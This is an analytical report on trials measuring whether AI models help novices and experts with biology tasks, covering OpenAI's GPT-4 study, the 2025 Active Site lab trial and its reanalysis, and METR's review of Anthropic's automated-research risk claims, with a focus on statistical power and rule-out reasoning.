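Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that OpenAI had analysed its data wrongly and that the results were worrying. He mainly objected to its use of a Bonferroni correction, a standard adjustment for running many tests. OpenAI made 50 comparisons between the groups, covering five measures, five tasks and two kinds of participant. If GPT-4 made no difference and each test had a 5% false-alarm rate, two or three of the 50 would look significant by luck. The correction makes such false alarms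 less likely by dividing 5% by the number of tests. If OpenAI counted all 50, each comparison had to reach a p-value of 0.001. With 25 people in each group, that requires an observed difference of about 0.92 standard deviations, compared with 0.47 for a single test.

Marcus replied that the correction is meant for researchers who search through many outcomes without a clear hypothesis. OpenAI had an obvious hypothesis, that access to GPT-4 makes people more accurate, and could have tested it once. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested nothing else, so the conclusion depends on the choice of analysis.

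| Treatment of the data | Result | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Correct for all the comparisons | No significant difference | Misses all but very large effects |
| Test total accuracy alone | Significant difference | Convincing only if planned as the main test |
| Count which way ten accuracy comparisons point | Nine favour GPT-4, about a 1% chance if each were a coin toss | The same people did all five tasks, so these are not ten separate tosses |
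| Count experts scoring 8 or more on one task | 4 of 25 with GPT-4, 1 of 25 without | A split at least this favourable to GPT-4 would occur 17% of the time by luck |

Marcus is right about the main question, because total accuracy is the natural test of whether GPT-4 helped, and the result suggests that it did. His other arguments are weaker. He notes that experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks and compares this to a 1-in-32 run of coin tosses, but if the GPT-4 group happened to include slightly better biologists, it would tend to do better on all five tasks anyway. He also observes that experts with GPT-4 were four times as likely to succeed at one task, but that comparison is based on five successes in total.

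The correction also suits safety research poorly, because it reduces false alarms at the expense of missing more real effects. OpenAI itself notes that a missed danger may be much worse than a false alarm. A developer that treats a null result as reassuring could make such a result more likely by measuring more outcomes, since each additional outcome makes the significance threshold stricter for all the others.

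Neither analysis shows whether the uplift was meaningful. OpenAI used a score of 8 as a rough mark of concern, but said nobody yet knew how much additional access to information would be dangerous. An equivalence test would have needed that threshold. On the task Marcus singled out, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-4's effect runs from 6 percentage points worse to 31 points better, so a verifier could not have used this result to rule out even a 30-point gain. Marcus could not have used it to prove a gain either, and he asked for a larger trial of experts with a single test registered in advance.

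### Novices with the models of 2025

The models tested in the 2024 trials were soon out of date. Fortune (2025) reported that in June 2025 OpenAI executives expected some successors of o3 to reach the company's high-risk class for biology, and that they were mainly concerned about people with little or no scientific training. RAND published the reassuring exercise in 2024, and less than two years later it published Brent and McKelvey's argument that current models increase the risk.

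Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested novices on computer-based tasks with and without models from 2025. Ten participants, who had mostly studied subjects such as English, film and psychology, answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between tasks with and without models. Another 47 had backgrounds in science, technology, engineering or mathematics and could program in Python, but had little or no experience of complex biology experiments. They did long coding and design tasks, and each was assigned to work either with or without models.

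Participants in the model condition could use several AI systems together, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, once it came out, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The other participants had the internet with Google's AI summaries turned off. Participants had much longer for each of the eight sets of tasks than the 20 to 30 minutes that OpenAI's participants typically took. These are the results for four of the sets.

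| Task set | Time limit | Novices with the internet | Novices with models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5 hours a question | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 1.5 hours a question | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| One task from the Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark (coding) | 5 hours | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| Long-Form Virology | 13 hours | 58.2% | 53.4% |

Novices with models did better on seven of the eight sets. Zhang and colleagues describe them as 4.16 times more accurate overall, but that figure is an odds ratio. Models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, a gain of 12 percentage points, or about three and a half times the internet score. If the internet score was exactly 5%, the confidence interval for the odds ratio corresponds to a gain of between 7 and 22 points. The trial is therefore strong evidence of uplift on these tasks, but a verifier who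 had set 10 points as the threshold for meaningful uplift could not quite have confirmed that the gain reached it.

The exception, Long-Form Virology, was a multi-step design problem. The researchers think models didn't help because every participant had been given the key scientific paper, so nobody had to search for it. Only 15 people did the task, too few to exclude a sizeable effect in either direction. Still, the result shows how much the baseline matters, because people who already have the right document may gain little from a model that could have found it for them.

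Four of the task sets had scores from experts, and novices with models beat the experts on three of them. On the Virology Capabilities Test, one of the three, the experts scored 22.2%. The experts scored higher on a test of molecular biology techniques, 32.5% to 25.3%. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and couldn't use models, while the novices had up to 90 minutes. The results therefore don't show that models made the novices as capable as experts.

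The trial has other weaknesses. Ten people answered most of the questions, and some participants had experience in evaluating models or writing prompts, so they may not represent novices in general. The researchers reported that 89.6% of participants with access to models gave no sign of difficulty in getting past safeguards. That figure comes from software that analysed participants' written comments, and some participants may have had difficulty without mentioning it.

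### When the model does better alone

Models working alone often outscored the novices who used them. Zhang and colleagues report that on the molecular biology test, models alone scored 49.2% and novices with models scored 25.3%. On LAB-Bench, the scores were 60.5% and 42.2%. The novices could often have got the correct answers from the models, but they didn't ask for them in the right way, didn't recognise them or didn't trust them. About half of the novices expressed uncertainty when different models gave different answers, and novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better.

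A trial with people can therefore substantially underestimate the help a model could give. A novice who had copied the better answers on the molecular biology test would have scored nearly twice as high. If a trial finds no uplift but the model does very well on its own, the verifier should suspect that participants failed to use available help, and should hesitate to certify that the model offers none.

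The score a model gets alone doesn't measure uplift either. Test questions give the relevant details in writing, whereas someone working on a real project has to notice a problem and describe it. Researchers can also pick out the best model after seeing the scores, but a novice has to choose one beforehand. On Humanity's Last Exam, the novices with models scored 27.8%, and the best model alone scored 21.1%. The novices may have added something by working through the questions with the models, but a few participants found some of the questions online, so the researchers stopped collecting data on that test early.

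A verifier should therefore ask for both the model's score alone and the score of people using it. If the model alone scores low on well-chosen tasks, a null result with people is more convincing, because the low score suggests that the model could give little help.

### Whose failure counts

A trial that finds no uplift for novices may be weak evidence about trained users, who can ask more precise questions, fill in missing steps and spot wrong answers. OpenAI noticed that its experts asked GPT-4 more detailed questions than its students did. The novices in the 2026 trial were poor judges of what they knew. Those with access to models were right only about 45% of the time when they said they were completely certain.

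The choice of measure can also affect which group appears to benefit more. Suppose a model raises novices' scores from 3 to 5 out of 10 and experts' scores from 7 to 8, and a usable answer needs at least 8. The novices' average gain is twice as large, but only the experts' answers have become usable.

Testing only experts creates the opposite problem, because it can miss help that matters to beginners. One RAND team said that LLM A saved time but offered nothing "that's not in the literature", and that its members could get 90% of what they needed from a paper. That may be a fair judgment from a team that included a biologist, but a beginner might not know that the paper existed or understand it, so the same answer could have been much more valuable to them. Mouton and colleagues similarly played down some alarming responses because they mostly repeated information readily available online,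 though what an expert can find easily may be hard for a beginner to find.

Experts who review transcripts instead of taking part in a trial can make the same mistake. They may correctly conclude that a model's answers contain nothing new to an expert, and then report that the model gives no uplift. A verifier can check this by testing whether beginners do better with some of those answers than with a search engine.

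Skill with AI is separate from knowledge of biology. One practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed expected little uplift for someone who had never used generative AI, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning about it. About half of the students in OpenAI's trial used language models every day, while very few of the experts did. OpenAI found no effect of previous use on accuracy, but its groups were too small to rule one out.

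Testing whether expertise changes uplift requires giving novices and experts the same model and tasks, with a comparison group for each. OpenAI's trial had these four groups, but its novices and experts used different versions of GPT-4. A valid test would also have to be large, because detecting a difference between two groups' uplifts takes about four times as many people in total as detecting an uplift of the same size in one group.

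### Flaws that make uplift look smaller

Paskov and colleagues interviewed practitioners who had worked on 16 trials in several fields, including six trials on biology. The practitioners described many problems that apply to any trial of AI, but several of these tend to make a model look less helpful than it is. Researchers who find uplift despite these problems can be more confident in their finding, while those who find none must show that the problems did not cause the null result.

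One of these problems is cheating by the comparison group. A patient in a drug trial usually can't buy the experimental drug, but someone told to use only the internet can open a chatbot in another tab. Suppose that 10% of people succeed without the model and 20% with it. If a fifth of the comparison group secretly uses the model, its success rate rises to 12%, and the measured gain falls from 10 points to 8. Researchers would then need over 50% more participants to detect the gain. Practitioners suggested monitoring participants, giving them restricted laptops and offering an amnesty after the trial to anyone who admits breaking the rules.

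Models can also change during a trial. One practitioner saw a publicly available model start refusing many more requests after an unannounced update. If this happened during a trial, participants who joined later would get less help, and the average result would not show the difference. Paskov and colleagues suggest that developers provide fixed versions for researchers, which would also let a verifier state exactly which model an attestation covers.

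Other flaws can exaggerate uplift. Researchers can hide from graders which participants had a model, but the participants themselves know, and those who expect it to help may try harder. Recruitment can bias the result in either direction, because students and scientists have to stand in for real attackers. A paid volunteer may give up long before a determined attacker would.

Published summaries often omit the details readers need to judge these problems. One practitioner said that developers' reports often leave it unclear whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or wrote a plan. Three of the 16 trials were not expected to be published at all. An outside verifier with access to withheld evidence could help considerably just by reporting who took part, how long they had and how the researchers kept the comparison group away from AI.

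### Whether novices matter most

Novices may deserve most of the attention because there are so many of them. Suppose there are 100 untrained people who want to cause a disaster for every trained biologist who does. Raising the novices' chance of success by 0.1 percentage points would then add as many capable attackers as raising the biologists' chance by 10 points. Experts also need less help, so a model might add few attackers from that group even if it made each expert's work easier.

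This is a good reason to test novices, but it makes a null result from a small trial less reassuring. Even if novices could never succeed without the model, the rule of three implies that about 3,000 would have to fail with it before a verifier could exclude a gain of 0.1 percentage points. The trials that Paskov and colleagues discuss had a median of 110 participants, and only three had more than 1,000.

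Anthropic's CB-2 threshold concerns well-funded teams working on novel weapons, and none of these three trials tested such a team. OpenAI's experts worked alone for a few hours on known threats. A trial of expert teams would need many people because each team counts as one result. RAND's 45 participants, for example, produced only 15 plans. If 10% of teams would succeed without the model, ruling out a gain of 10 percentage points would take about 110 teams with the model and 110 without it. At three people per team, that is 660 highly trained scientists, who would all spend weeks or months learning to plan something dangerous. A verifier of a CB-2 rule-out is therefore unlikely to have a large trial to rely on, and will have to depend mainly on tests of the model and the judgment of a few experts.

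## The 2025 laboratory trial and its reanalysis

Researchers have measured uplift in a large laboratory trial only for novices. In the summer of 2025, the non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt tasks that stand in for steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use AI models as well as the internet, the rest only the internet, and the two groups did about equally well. In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND reexamined the participants' notebooks and chat transcripts and found that bad advice from the models may have caused much of the failure.

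### How the trial worked

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Participants also measured tiny volumes of liquid as a warm-up and the amount of RNA in a sample as an extra task. The researchers chose safe materials and made sure the products of the tasks could not be combined into anything dangerous.

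Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June 26 and August 22. Active Site told them what to produce but not how. They had to find a method, work out what the equipment did and choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items. They could try each task as often as they liked.

Most participants were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject, but none had more than two weeks of practical experience in the main techniques. Those who took a test of non-verbal reasoning averaged about 115, against a population average of 100. The trial's "novices" were therefore fairly able students with little laboratory experience, close to the kind of user Anthropic's CB-1 threshold describes.

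Active Site randomly assigned 77 people to the group with models and 76 to the group without. The first group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. The companies' safety classifiers, filters that block dangerous exchanges, were off, so blocked answers probably don't explain the result. The models were mostly those available in June, because OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about two weeks before the trial ended and Claude Opus 4.1 in the final week.

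The trial avoided several problems that practitioners had described to Paskov and colleagues. Software blocked chatbots and AI search summaries for the internet group, and only four of its members admitted to occasionally using AI. Excluding those four changed none of the conclusions. All participants had four hours of training in using language models before they learned which group they were in. Couriers collected the samples under code names and mixed the two groups' work together, so the scientists who assessed it did not know who had used a model.

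The researchers registered their main outcome before the trial and wrote their analysis code before they learned who was in which group. They changed some rules along the way. For example, they cut the yield required for success in virus production to a fifth of the original figure, because they had given participants too little material to reach it. They did not know which group this change would favour when they made it.

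The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI developers, helped fund the trial. It and another funder, Sentinel Bio, each had a representative on the advisory board, but Hong and colleagues say that funders had no authority over the design. The researchers also published their code, so outsiders can check the analysis.

### What the two groups achieved

The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so, compared with five of the 76 without. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The table gives the results for each task, and its last column shows the 95% confidence interval for the difference in success rates, in percentage points.

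| Task | With models | Internet only | Interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 9.9 worse to 6.9 better |
| Growing cells (core) | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.8 worse to 28.1 better |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 15.6% | 18.4% | 14.9 worse to 9.2 better |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18.2% | 11.8% | 5.2 worse to 17.8 better |
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 81.8% | 77.6% | 8.6 worse to 16.9 better |
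| Measuring RNA (extra) | 10.4% | 6.6% | 5.6 worse to 13.4 better |

The strongest sign of uplift came in growing cells. People with models did nearly 14 points better, a difference that just missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference was 17 points and significant (p = 0.025), but that comparison is less reliable because people chose whether to keep attending, so those who stayed in one group may differ from those who stayed in the other. People with models also succeeded about six days sooner on average and needed fewer attempts.

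Hong and colleagues did not apply the kind of correction for multiple tests that Marcus criticised in OpenAI's trial. They argued that it would be too conservative because each task measured a distinct skill. Omitting the correction made uplift easier to detect, but they still found no significant difference on any single task when they counted every participant.

After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers also built a statistical model that combined all five tasks and allowed for differences in difficulty and in people's ability. They estimated that AI models would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The main outcome's interval has the same upper limit by coincidence.) The estimated probability that the AI models helped at all was 85.5%. This analysis deserves less weight than one the researchers had planned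 in advance.

The researchers found a similar pattern when they divided four of the tasks into steps. A larger share of the group with models reached each step, except for the last step in assembling DNA, so that group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps. For each task, the estimated probability that models helped people get further was between 81% and 96%. The count of 21 out of 22 is weaker evidence than it seems, because everyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones. If the group with models happened to contain a few more capable people, it would be ahead at most of the steps even if the models didn't help.

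The best estimate is that the models helped a little. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* says the main result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect", but adds that one or two lucky participants could have changed that result.

### Why the result is not a rule-out

The interval for the main outcome includes both a halving and a doubling of the success rate. A verifier who had decided beforehand that a doubling would be meaningful uplift could not rule it out on this evidence.

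Active Site had expected the trial to be much more informative. Its pilots suggested that 18.8% of people would complete the core tasks with the internet and 40.4% with models. With about 75 people per group, the trial would have had a 90% chance of detecting a difference that big. At those rates, about 14 people in the internet group and 31 in the model group would have finished, but only nine did in the whole trial.

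With so few successes, the trial had little power to detect smaller effects. Hong and colleagues calculated afterwards that it had about a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2, which would mean a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to 12.3%, and a 73% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3, which would mean a rise to 17.4%. (The odds are the number of successes divided by the number of failures.) If models had raised novices' success rate to 12.3%, a trial like this would have produced a null result nearly two times out of three.

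The trial had a 36% chance of detecting an effect of that size, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there was no effect. By Bayes' rule, a reader who began with even odds that the models had such an effect, and who learned only that the result was not significant, should lower the probability from 50% to 40%. The actual counts are somewhat more reassuring. If models made no difference, there would be about a 25% chance that exactly four of the nine finishers came from the group with models. If models doubled the success rate, the chance would be about 10%. A reader who takes this into account should end up just under 30%, which is a substantial drop but still far from ruling out the effect.

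A trial designed to exclude a doubling would need many more people. If the baseline is 6.6%, a doubling is a gain of 6.6 percentage points. Suppose that the models truly make no difference, and that researchers want a 90% chance of excluding such a gain with a one-sided error rate of 2.5%. By the usual normal approximation, the number of people needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 1.28)² × 2 × 0.066 × 0.934 ÷ 0.066² ≈ 300.

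That is four times as many as Active Site had. Under more lenient rules, with an 80% chance and a 5% error rate, the trial would still need about 175 participants per group. These figures treat the 6.6% as known. If the claim is about the ratio, the researchers have to allow for uncertainty in both groups' success rates, and the number rises to about 620 per group.

The trial lacked power mainly because the tasks were too hard. By the same formula, about 90 people per group would have been enough to rule out a doubling if 18.8% of the internet group had finished, as planned. In Anthropic's 2024 pilot, by contrast, the tasks were too easy.

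The conclusion is different if the verifier measures uplift in percentage points. The interval for completing all three core tasks has an upper limit of 6.9 points, so a verifier who had set 10 points as the threshold for meaningful uplift could have claimed to rule it out for that outcome. This is the strongest case for treating the trial as reassuring, and it is a fair one, but it holds partly because hardly anyone could finish in eight weeks. If models mainly save time, as the results for growing cells suggest, the gap might be wider after sixteen weeks. The same verifier also could not have ruled out a 10-point gain in growing cells or producing a virus.

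### What the trial does establish

The trial does rule out the large effects that many people expected. While it was under way, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 forecasters with strong records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the result. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* that the median prediction was that 12% of participants would complete the core tasks with the internet and 27% with models. The virologists' predictions were furthest from the result, at 30% and 40%. The 95% interval for the true success rate with models runs from about 2% to 13%, so 27% was much too high for people like the participants, given eight weeks and the models of mid-2025.

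The trial also provides the first baseline for what people can do with only the internet. Of the 76 participants in that group, five completed the core tasks and over half learned to grow cells, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be difficult because people normally learn it from a mentor. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. These results are evidence in the dispute over tacit knowledge because they suggest that a student with YouTube and time to practise can learn some supposedly unteachable skills.

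Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, wrote for METR (2026) that this baseline will make later trials easier to interpret. If a future trial found uplift of 15 percentage points, for example, people would have a better idea of what that meant for security. He also stressed that the trial covered only one threat model, a novice trying to do laboratory work, and that studies of expert teams designing new weapons would be much harder to run.

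The result changed the forecasters' estimates only slightly. Their median estimate of the chance that a human-caused outbreak in 2028 would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of the 65 who answered both surveys, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. When Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a repeat in which 25% succeeded with models and only 5% without, the median rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. The imagined success shifted the median more than the real null result did, partly because a fivefold uplift would be so striking and partly because the actual trial left so many questions unanswered.

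Both groups also did worse than forecasters expected, which suggests that the laboratory work is harder for novices than experts had thought. That is good news about the risk, but it has little to do with AI, so a verifier shouldn't count it as evidence that a model gives no help.

Hong and colleagues warn that their results "may not be appropriate for use as an estimate of 'worst-case frontier risk'", a phrase they take from Wallace and colleagues' test of gpt-oss. Active Site instead measured how much models helped novices who had a few hours of training, many of whom made limited use of the models. Two in five never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment can help a model identify what went wrong. Some participants hardly used the models, while the heaviest user generated 1.4 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

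Heavier use of the models didn't predict success at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to check. This might mean that the models weren't much use, but people who are struggling probably ask more questions, which would hide any benefit from asking. The researchers also note that the trial didn't test newer models specialised in biology or software that people may build around general models.

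The trial may also have made the work easier than it would be for an attacker. Active Site provided the laboratory and materials and simplified some tasks, and participants didn't have to combine the steps into one project. The 6.6% is therefore not an estimate of how many novices could make a virus on their own. A developer can cite these differences as reasons to think the real risk is lower, and a critic can cite the limited use of the models as a reason to think uplift is higher, but the trial can't show which matters more.

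### What the notebooks showed

One explanation for the null result was that the models' advice was good enough to help, but novices lacked the manual skill to use it. The intermediate results seemed to support this. To assemble DNA, participants first had to work out which pieces to request from a library, which needs only a computer. Hong and colleagues recorded that 60 of the 77 people with models requested materials, and that 56 of those 60 requested the correct ones. Only 12 people then produced the right DNA, so 44 seemed to have failed at the laboratory bench despite having the right materials.

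Hong and colleagues had already noticed that models often suggested incorrect sequences and materials for this task. Joe Torres, another senior author, told Hindustan Times that models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". But nobody had published a count of how many people this affected.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) provided a reanalysis for SecureBio and RAND on November 6, in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*. Many people whose requests the trial had counted as correct had asked for several pieces of DNA, only some of which were right. The laboratory notebooks showed which pieces people then used. The researchers therefore reclassified each person by their last attempt and checked whether their chosen method could have worked.

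| What happened to the 77 people with models | Original count | Count from notebooks |
|---|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 | 17 |
| Chose the wrong pieces | 4 | 27 |
| Chose the right pieces but the wrong method | Not counted separately | 4 |
| Had a workable plan but did not succeed | 44 | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |

Only 29 people had a combination of pieces and method that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. The success rate would be 21% if we assumed that all 56 people in the original count had a workable plan. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the practical stage was less of an obstacle than it had seemed and that the models' mistakes may partly explain why the trial found so little uplift.

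The 41% is the success rate of people who had already made the right choices. The others might not have matched it even if somebody had corrected their plans, because people who chose well may also have been more careful, more able or further ahead of schedule, all of which would help in the laboratory. Participants with higher reasoning scores were more likely to succeed at growing cells, which is some evidence for this. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore say that the success rate "could be as high as 41%".

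Classifying people by their last attempt may push the figure up further. Someone might choose the right pieces, fail at the bench, blame the choice and switch to the wrong pieces. This would count as a planning failure in the reanalysis, although the first attempt failed for lack of manual skill. People who succeeded would have had no reason to switch. The figure is also imprecise because it is based on only 29 people, with a 95% interval from about 26% to 59%.

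These counts also cover only the people with models. In the internet group, 14 of 76 people succeeded at the same task, slightly more than in the group with models. Researchers would need to know how many people in the internet group had workable plans before they could say that bad advice cancelled out the benefit of having a model. The original paper found that both groups requested the right materials at similar rates, but it used the loose definition of a correct request, which the notebooks showed to be misleading.

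Even so, the reanalysis seriously weakens the idea that manual skill was the main barrier at this task. By the new count, 31 people requested materials but ended up with a plan that could not work, and 17 had a workable plan but didn't succeed. Some of the 31 would no doubt have failed at the bench too, but without a workable plan they couldn't find out.

### What better advice might have changed

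The reason participants failed affects how long the trial's result stays reassuring. If they lacked manual skill, a better chatbot would do little to help them, but if the chatbot gave them wrong information, the next version might not make the same mistakes.

Rodriguez and colleagues gave newer models the same problems and report that the 2026 models avoided several of the consequential mistakes that the mid-2025 models had made. The older models were also much less reliable when the prompt was poorly written, a serious weakness for helping novices, who often don't know which details to include. The researchers expect that a new trial with better models could find more uplift.

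If all 60 people who requested materials had received a workable plan, and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 of the 77 would have assembled the DNA. That is 32%, compared with the actual 16% and the internet group's 18%. The 14-point difference from the internet group would exceed the 10-point threshold used in earlier examples. This rough estimate is probably too high because of the selection described above, and it covers only one of the three core tasks. It also assumes that everyone would follow the advice, but the novices Zhang and colleagues studied often failed to use correct answers that models could give them.

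Better answers from a model are therefore a reason to repeat the trial but can't replace it. Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. After seeing the 2025 result, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected only 7% of people with models to succeed in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030. They made those predictions before the reanalysis, and some might now give higher figures.

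The reanalysis does not change the null result. Four people with models and five without completed the core tasks. Blinded assessors judged completion from what participants had made, so reclassifying the intermediate steps cannot change those counts. Hong and colleagues' interval is also as wide as before. A verifier could still truthfully report that the trial found no significant uplift from mid-2025 models. But a verifier who had added that novices would gain little from later models because they lacked manual skill would have relied on an explanation that the notebooks contradict.

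Outside reviewers often have to choose between reading a summary table and reading the raw records. Here the table was misleading, though not intentionally. It recorded whether a participant's request included the right materials, which was a reasonable measure of progress but couldn't show what the participant did next. To find that out, a second team had to compare the requests with the notebooks and transcripts, and its results appeared more than fourteen months after the trial ended.

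### The Los Alamos pilot

A much smaller laboratory study points towards uplift but can't establish it. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Each had about three days to get harmless bacteria to make a particular protein. All ten could use the internet, and five could also use OpenAI's o1 model.

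On the first attempt, three of the five people with the model completed the task, compared with one of the five without it. Chance alone would produce a split at least this favourable to the model 26% of the time. With five people in each group, the result would have needed to be something like four successes to none to count as statistically significant.

Participants could then try again, and four of the five with the model eventually succeeded. The internet group's total is unclear because the paper reports one success on the first attempt and one more on the second, but gives the total as three. Experts also gave some guidance to people who got stuck, so the final figures don't show what either group could have done without that help.

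The pilot showed how models can fail in a laboratory. In early sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that handled video and sound, and it kept telling them to press a red button on machines that had no red button. The o1 model seemed to avoid this, but some people said its long answers slowed them down. A developer could fix such problems quite quickly, so a null result that depended on them would soon be out of date.

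Romero-Severson and colleagues at Los Alamos conclude that researchers should give up formal hypothesis tests in studies like this, because people vary too much and samples will always be small, and should instead collect detailed observations of how a model helps or fails to help. The reanalysis of Active Site's trial partly supports them, since it used individual participants' records to explain a result that the statistics could not. But a verifier can't work out from such observations how large an effect a study has excluded. That is the most important number in a rule-out, and the researchers' advice would leave it out, because finding it requires counting successes among enough people.

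Their other main suggestion, which is more useful for rule-outs, is to divide a task into segments and let everyone attempt each one, even those who failed the segment before. If Active Site had recorded each person's choice of materials and then given the right ones to everyone who had chosen wrongly, it could have measured manual skill in all participants instead of only the 29 who got that far, and compared the two groups at the bench on equal terms. This help would distort the count of people who complete the whole sequence unaided, so researchers would have to record that outcome before stepping in, or run the segments as a separate trial.

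Cost makes it hard to do either at the scale needed to rule out meaningful help. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, according to METR. Righetti thinks the shortage of people who can run such studies is a bigger problem than money, and wants trials about twice a year, each testing several models. Adding a model to a trial is fairly cheap, since much of the expense is recruiting participants and equipping a laboratory. But researchers need a separate group of participants for each model they want to rule out individually, and each group would need about 300 people to exclude a doubling from a 6.6% baseline.

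## What outside reviewers of unpublished evidence have concluded

Few models will get a laboratory trial of that size, so a developer reassuring the public about a new model relies mostly on its own tests and on experts it has chosen. Developers have occasionally let outsiders examine this evidence, and METR has described one such review in detail. The review dealt with AI research instead of biology, but as in a biological rule-out, the claim was that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

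### METR and the survey of 16 employees

In its *Risk Report* (February 2026), Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met this threshold. In a policy update the same month, Anthropic admitted that ruling out this ability required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

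METR examined the argument between March 6 and April 27, 2026. According to its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave a small team the survey questions, details of its follow-up with respondents, an internal review of the report and some results from its monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up research. The team could discuss these with Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel. It also had material from METR's earlier review (2026) of the risk that the same model might sabotage its users' work. That material included answers to more than two dozen questions and five passages missing from the public version of Anthropic's sabotage report.

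METR judged each major claim on whether Anthropic had explained its evidence clearly, whether the reasoning supported the claim, and whether METR agreed. Three of the claims form a short argument.

| Anthropic's claim | METR's view of the reasoning | Did METR agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 can't fully automate research in key fields, or come close | Significant issues | Yes |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Uncertain |
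| The risk of a catastrophe from such automation is very low | Significant issues | Yes |

METR accepted the premise and the conclusion but was not sure that the second followed from the first. For example, a model that ran all the experiments while people chose the direction of research could speed up AI progress enormously without fully automating anything. Anthropic had also assumed that automation would become dangerous in AI research before other fields. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an explicit argument for it.

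The survey had more basic problems. The most reassuring answer the form offered to the key question was that replacement within three months was unlikely, defined as a less than 50% chance. An employee who put the chance at 45% and one who put it at 0.1% would have ticked the same box, so even unanimous answers could not show that the chance was very low. Employees read in the introduction that the survey was a main input to ruling the threshold in or out, and the key table covered capabilities "we don't expect to see". METR thought this wording might encourage reassuring answers. It also doubted that employees could answer accurately, because its own research on programmers had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated estimates of AI's effect on people's work.

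Five of the 16 employees initially gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had either had an easier or different threshold in mind or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on them, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. Checking only the alarming answers can bias the result even without pressure, because nobody asked the 11 employees who gave the reassuring answer whether they had understood the question, and some of them may have misunderstood it too.

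A developer could easily make the same mistakes when surveying biologists. If it asks ten of them whether a model could replace a leading specialist, and the lowest option is "unlikely", their answers won't support a claim that the danger is remote, even if all ten choose that option. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage. It also recommended surveying more people, using neutral wording and reporting how long each person had used the model.

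### What the unpublished material changed

The correspondence revealed an error in Anthropic's summary. Anthropic had counted one of the five employees among those who thought the model fell short, although that person had never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. METR said it would be more accurate to report that 15 people put the chance below 50% after follow-up and that one did not directly answer. It expected Anthropic to correct this, so it wrote separate reviews of the report as it stood and as it should read after the correction. Readers could not have found the error from the public documents alone, though it did not change METR's conclusion.

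The unpublished material also gave METR "meaningful additional evidence" that the risk was low, including examples of mistakes that Opus 4.6 made, but not enough for METR to agree that the risk was very low. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with that conclusion if it had been limited to the evidence Anthropic presented in the report. It agreed because of its own tests and because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that the model had substantially automated a dangerous field.

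METR therefore concluded that the claim was true but that the evidence in the report was "inadequate to establish this". The two judgments are compatible. Suppose "very low" means a chance below 1% that the model is dangerous, and a reader starts at 10%. If the developer's evidence is twice as likely to appear when a model is harmless as when it is dangerous, the reader's estimate falls to about 5%. Outside evidence that is 20 times as likely to appear when a model is harmless then lowers it to about 0.3%. The reader can now accept the claim, even though the developer's evidence alone did not establish it. To call the claim false, the reader would need evidence that the model is dangerous, and METR reported none.

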